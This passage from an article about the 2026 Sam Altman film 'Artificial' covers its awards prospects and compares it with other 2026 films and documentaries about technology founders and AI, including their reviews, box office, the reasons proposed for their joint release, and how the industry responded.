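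The Academy's actors branch chooses the acting nominees, and the whole membership then votes for the winners. Actors may be kinder than critics to a performance that takes such visible risks. They have nominated Garfield twice for best actor, for *Hacksaw Ridge* and *tick, tick... BOOM!*, but he has never won. He played a real person in both films, as Cillian Murphy did in *Oppenheimer*, which won him the award in 2024.

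Garfield would probably face strong competition for best actor from Malkovich, whom Coyle calls an Oscar front-runner along with Moore. Coyle's view is also a forecast, though the Gotham prize gives it some support. Garfield's performance also divides people more than is ideal for a nomination, but members rank their choices, so a performance that many of them put first can do better than one that everybody mildly likes.

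Borisov's chances depend partly on his category. The film follows Sutskever for much of its length, which would ordinarily make Borisov a lead, but distributors often campaign for one of two leads as a supporting actor so that they do not compete. No film has had two nominees for best actor since *Amadeus*, at the 1985 awards. Distributors can only recommend a category, and the actors branch decides it by vote. Borisov was a supporting nominee for *Anora*, which may make voters more inclined to place him in that category again.

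## Other films of 2026 about technology leaders

*Artificial* is one of four films about famous technology founders that American distributors scheduled for the last three months of 2026. Journalists called them a trend before most people could see them. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Are This Fall's Favorite Movie Villains* previewed the season's "truly unsympathetic baddies". In *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, Pandey (2026) wrote that "Hollywood's hottest villain right now is the tech billionaire".

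| Film | Director | Leader portrayed | Form | US release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Reckoning* | Aaron Sorkin | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Drama | 9 October |
| *Musk* | Alex Gibney | Elon Musk | Documentary | 9 October in select theaters, 16 October nationwide |
| *You Can See Everything* | Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim | Elizabeth Holmes, founder of Theranos | Experimental documentary | 16 October |
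| *Artificial* | Luca Guadagnino | Sam Altman | Comedy drama | 25 December |

### Zuckerberg, Musk and Holmes

Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network*, wrote and directed *The Social Reckoning*. The film leads up to 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of internal documents about the harm the company's products could do. Haugen (Mikey Madison) and the Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz (Jeremy Allen White) are the heroes. Jeremy Strong replaces Jesse Eisenberg as Mark Zuckerberg.

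The word "villain" fits this Zuckerberg well. In The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains*, Monica Castillo calls the character "relatively one-note", a man so focused on success that he will not risk it for any other cause. She thinks Sorkin tried to understand Zuckerberg in 2010 and now sees him as cut off from humanity. During the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the character resists acting and says Facebook is not in the business of censorship. He eventually blocks Donald Trump, but only because his advisers push him into it. Peter Bradshaw of The Guardian described him as "basically evil", and Guy Lodge of Variety thought he was "a dead end" as drama.

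Rotten Tomatoes counted 54 percent of 277 reviews of *The Social Reckoning* as positive. Associated Press' *The movie about a Facebook whistleblower who leaked incriminating details disappoints* (2026) estimated its opening weekend at $5.5 million from 2,606 North American theaters. McGowan (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg gets the last laugh as ‘The Social Reckoning’ flops*, put it at about $5 million, which placed the film fifth. *The Social Network* had opened with $22 million. A hurricane on the Gulf Coast probably kept some people at home, but ticket sales fell by 73 percent in the second weekend, so the weather was not the main problem. The film has made $18.3 million worldwide and cost at least $30 million to produce.

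Gibney's *Musk* runs almost four hours, with a 10-minute intermission in theaters. It won acclaim at the Venice Film Festival in September. Its interviewees include Musk's first wife, Justine Musk, the Tesla co-founder Martin Eberhard, and Geoffrey Hinton. Its producers include Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. Zeitchik (2026), in *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, says Gibney analyzes how Musk gained his power and what he does with it, including surveillance and, allegedly, possible election rigging.

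Nicole Sperling, who covers Hollywood for The New York Times, said in Marketplace's *Hollywood is releasing a slew of tech films* (2026) that the documentary *Musk* had "started off very strong". It has grossed only about $760,000, so she presumably meant strong for a long documentary in few theaters.

HBO plans to show *Musk* in January, which should bring the film a much larger audience. Sperling pointed out that David Ellison, the chief executive of HBO's new owner, Skydance, is close to Trump and might prefer not to broadcast a documentary about Musk. She had seen "no hesitation" so far.

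Holmes is in a Texas prison for defrauding investors in her company, Theranos, which falsely claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Fielder, a comedian known for elaborate social experiments, and Oppenheim, a documentary maker, followed her in the weeks before she went to prison. A24, the distributor, advertises the film as an "intimate portrait of an enigmatic felon" that becomes a three-year "journey into the abyss".

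The film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 30 September, five days before *Artificial* premiered. Ryan headlined his review "Just ... Wow", and Zeitchik says the film dazzled critics generally. Zeitchik argues that Holmes and her husband, Billy Evans, embody a Silicon Valley belief that pluck and smooth talk can achieve anything, though he concedes that she is less relevant today than the other three.

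Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman still run some of the world's most powerful companies, whereas Holmes has no company and a jury convicted her almost five years ago. Gibney made a documentary about her, *The Inventor*, in 2019. A new documentary about her is as much true crime as an attack on the technology industry.

### The year's AI documentaries

Three documentaries about AI also reached audiences in 2026 but get less attention in the articles about villains. In the best known, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts what kind of world his child will inherit. He and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, interviewed Altman, Dario Amodei and Sutskever, along with some of the industry's harshest critics.

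Focus Features, which later declined to buy *Artificial*, released *The AI Doc* in March, and the film took in $1.3 million. Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* places it about halfway between predictions of an apocalypse and claims that AI will solve every social problem. Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* calls it "more measured" than its rivals but sometimes pandering, and describes a cautiously optimistic ending and a list of things viewers can do. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86 percent of 57 reviews as positive.

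In *Ghost in the Machine*, Valerie Veatch traces modern ideas of intelligence to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity through selective breeding, and argues that this gave artificial intelligence a rotten foundation. She deliberately left chief executives out of the film. In Inverse's *Robot Overlord Watch*, she said that technology leaders already fill the newspapers and that "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices". She added that films that include them end up concluding that "the boys" should keep building their toys.

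Veatch's criticism applies to hostile portraits as well as friendly ones. A drama about a wicked founder still puts the founder at the center, and viewers may leave thinking that a nicer person in the same job would solve the problem. Veatch's film attacks the industry's ideas instead, so it has no villain in the usual sense, though it may be the most hostile of the year.

The third documentary, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, is a comedy of sorts. Altman turned down Adam Bhala Lough's requests for an interview, so Lough had a chatbot built to imitate him. Lough took the "Sam Bot" home, where his son became friends with it, and began using it to help direct the film. The film premiered in March 2025 and had a limited theatrical release in 2026. Critics mostly liked it, but Jacob Oller of The A.V. Club thought that using generative AI, even to show that it is useless, was a way of accepting defeat.

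Liedtke (2026) writes in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* that *Deepfaking Sam Altman* and *The AI Doc* both depict AI as a "ravenous parasite" feeding on human knowledge, creativity and empathy. This is harsher than Hyperallergic's description of *The AI Doc*, but it still presents the technology as the threat, and Altman mainly as someone who would not return Lough's calls.

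### *Ink* and *Primetime*

Yorke groups *Artificial* and *The Social Reckoning* with two films that are not about technology companies. Danny Boyle's *Ink* is about Rupert Murdoch and the rise of the British tabloid newspaper. Oppenheim's *Primetime* is about the television journalism of the 2000s that lured suspected sexual predators and caught them on camera.

In Yorke's view, all four films feature dangerous men who set out to control the public to gain power. She finds the theme tired and says the execution varies greatly. Her grouping is reasonable, since newspapers, television, social networks and chatbots all shape what people believe. But it weakens the claim that Hollywood has turned on the technology industry in particular. If Murdoch belongs in the group, the subject is media power, which filmmakers have been attacking since at least *Citizen Kane*.

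### Why the films came out together

#### Public distrust

Americans distrust AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In all five surveys that Our World in Data compared in November, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In a September CNN poll, a large majority were more concerned than excited about AI and about the data centers that run it (Sottile, 2026, *Hollywood turns on big tech*).

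The films were started too early for these polls to explain why they were made. Sorkin said in April 2024 that he was writing about Facebook and the Capitol attack, and he shot the film in late 2025. Rich's script for *Artificial* was in circulation by the summer of 2025. Gibney announced *Musk* in March 2023, and Fielder and Oppenheim must have been filming by that spring, when Holmes went to prison. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 52 percent of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, but anyone who approved a film that early still had to guess what the public's mood would be several years later.

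The polls also measure opinions about AI, which is the main subject of only one of the four films. Katie Drummond, the editor of WIRED, told Sottile she thinks many Americans resent very rich people who "foist technology on them", and have few outlets for that resentment. This broader explanation fits the films better, since it could apply to Facebook and even to Theranos. But *The Social Reckoning* did not sell many tickets, so resentment may explain newspaper articles about the films better than it explains demand for them.

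#### Hollywood's quarrel with AI companies

Zeitchik sees the films as revenge, arguing that writers and directors are finally answering the engineers after years of hearing that AI would replace them. The Contrarian similarly suggests that filmmakers are confronting the billionaires who have "swallowed up their industry".

The writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 lasted so long partly because of AI, and the unions won limits on its use in scripts and on copying actors' likenesses. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that could imitate existing characters and styles. Fortune (2025) compared OpenAI to Napster, the file-sharing service that upended the music business, because OpenAI had bypassed studios and talent agencies. TheWrap reported that Sean Astin, the president of the actors' union, said OpenAI's copyright policy threatened "the economic foundation of our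 entire industry". The talent agency CAA, which later looked for a buyer for *Artificial*, accused OpenAI of dismissing creators' rights.

According to The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies*, the directors' union won a rule in its 2026 contract requiring production companies to tell directors in advance if they will have to use AI.

Revenge is a poor explanation for the films, though. Sora 2 came out when Guadagnino had almost finished shooting, so it cannot have inspired *Artificial*. The strikes could have, but Rich has said he was motivated by a friend's warnings about the danger of AI, not by the threat to screenwriters. Holmes never threatened anyone's job in Hollywood. The studios that pay for films also do not share all their employees' grievances. One belongs to Amazon, and others want to use AI to cut costs.

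#### Earlier films about founders

*The Social Network* grossed about $225 million worldwide on a budget of $40 million and was nominated for best picture. That success was reason enough for a studio to want another film like it, whatever it thought of Facebook. Sorkin was discussing a sequel as early as January 2019, well before the strikes or ChatGPT. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) suggests that he may also have wanted to atone for the first film. Sperling explains the wider interest by saying that the founders are now the richest men in the world, and people want to know how they got there and what the money did to them.

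Several writers present the new films as a sharp break from earlier ones. Pandey contrasts them with *Jobs* and *Something Ventured*, which celebrated founders and investors, and quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara: "when you fall out of love, you fall out of love fast." The A.V. Club compares them with *Pirates of Silicon Valley*, a late-1990s television film that portrayed Steve Jobs and Bill Gates as rivals who both brought welcome change.

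The break with older films is only partial, and critics disagree about which of those films were admiring. Castillo counts *Steve Jobs* (2015), which Sorkin also wrote, among the "breathless biopics", whereas Ocula's *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?* lists it with *Ex Machina* (2014) as a film about the arrogance of technology founders. In *Ex Machina*, a reclusive billionaire imprisons the intelligent robots he builds. Filmmakers were suspicious of such men long before most of the public was, but they have only more recently begun attacking living executives by name.

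#### Coincidence

Rival studios sometimes release similar films close together without any shared plan. Siegler mentions *Dante's Peak* and *Volcano* in 1997, and *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both about objects from space heading for Earth, in 1998. He says the four films of 2026 are a lot for a coincidence, but also much less alike than two films about volcanoes.

The release calendar makes it more likely that the films' timing is a coincidence. Distributors save serious films for adults until the autumn, when the big festivals are over or under way and awards voters are paying attention. Four such films finished at any time in 2026 would probably have come out within about three months of each other. *Artificial* is among them only because Neon chose an earlier release date than Amazon had.

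The most convincing explanation combines several of these. Between 2021 and 2023, Haugen leaked her documents, Musk bought Twitter, a jury convicted Holmes, and OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman. Each event was an obvious subject for a film, and a good film takes two or three years to make. *The Social Network* had shown that such stories could make money, and the awards season brought the films' release dates closer together. Public distrust of AI helps explain why journalists found the pattern so striking.

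### How the industry has replied

Altman has said the most of the four. He spoke to Vanity Fair, and Sottile reported that he also told CNBC the film "looks like an awful movie", judging by the trailer, though he appreciated people's creativity. Zeitchik thinks Altman is worried that audiences will take the film as accurate. He may be, but mild mockery is also the sensible response from someone who doesn't want to give a film more publicity.

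Musk's representatives made legal threats over Gibney's documentary, according to Pandey, and Musk himself replied with crude insults on X, the social network he owns.

X, TikTok, Meta and YouTube also refused at first to carry advertisements for *Musk*, though Zeitchik writes that Meta and YouTube later reversed their decisions. Musk owns only X, which had an obvious conflict of interest. Meta competes with X and would gain little by shielding him, so its refusal more likely came from cautious rules about political advertising. A small distributor like Bleecker Street, which released *Musk* in the United States, depends on companies like these to publicize its film.

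### Whether such films change minds

Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, suggests that the films could damage the industry's plans for AI or "backfire spectacularly" on Hollywood. Zeitchik explains that AI companies need huge numbers of customers to justify what investors have paid, so a bad reputation could eventually cost them money. It is also plausible that the films could backfire on Hollywood, since technology companies own studios and streaming services and could stop paying for films that annoy them.

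There is little evidence yet for either. The Contrarian doubts that anyone who doesn't already despise these men will buy a ticket. It also wonders whether some viewers will admire them, as Ryan fears audiences admired the stockbroker in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The audiences have also been too small to shift national opinion. By 25 October *The Social Reckoning* had taken $9.1 million in the United States and Canada. Even at $10 a ticket, that is fewer than a million people. At the same price, about 130,000 people paid to see *The AI Doc* and 76,000 to see *Musk*.

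A large audience might not make much difference either, because people can dislike a founder and still use the product. Millions of people saw *The Social Network* (2010), which portrayed Mark Zuckerberg unflatteringly, but Facebook grew from about 500 million users that year to a billion two years later.

A film could still matter by reaching a few influential people, or by giving everyone else a vivid example to use in arguments. Researchers could test the wider effect by surveying people before and after they watched *Artificial* and comparing them with similar people who had not seen it. A single survey comparing viewers with non-viewers would prove little, because people who distrust Altman are probably more likely to see the film.

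### "Wave" and "villain"

Three films about technology founders opened within eight days in October, and a fourth is coming at Christmas, so the release schedule can fairly be called a "wave". Netflix is also preparing *The Altruists*, a series about Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency exchange founder in prison for fraud.

Sony was the only major studio to release one of the four films in the United States. The others went to A24, Bleecker Street and Neon, and several larger companies had turned *Artificial* down, so the films don't reflect a decision by Hollywood's studios to go after the technology industry. Ocula reports that Darren Aronofsky's film about Musk and a film by Ben Affleck and Matt Damon about the investor Peter Thiel seem to have stalled for unknown reasons. The losses on *The Social Reckoning* give studios another reason to hesitate over such films.

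The word "villain" fits the two dramas better than the two documentaries. It describes Strong's Zuckerberg accurately, and it matches what many critics saw in Garfield's Altman. The Verge, as quoted by Pandey, called him "a manipulative, power-hungry psychopath who lies as easily as he breathes", though Gohil and a few others found him harder to judge. Gibney's *Musk* is an investigation and should be judged on whether its allegations are true. Holmes is already a convicted criminal, so her documentary did not need to portray her as one, and A24 is marketing her mainly as a mystery.
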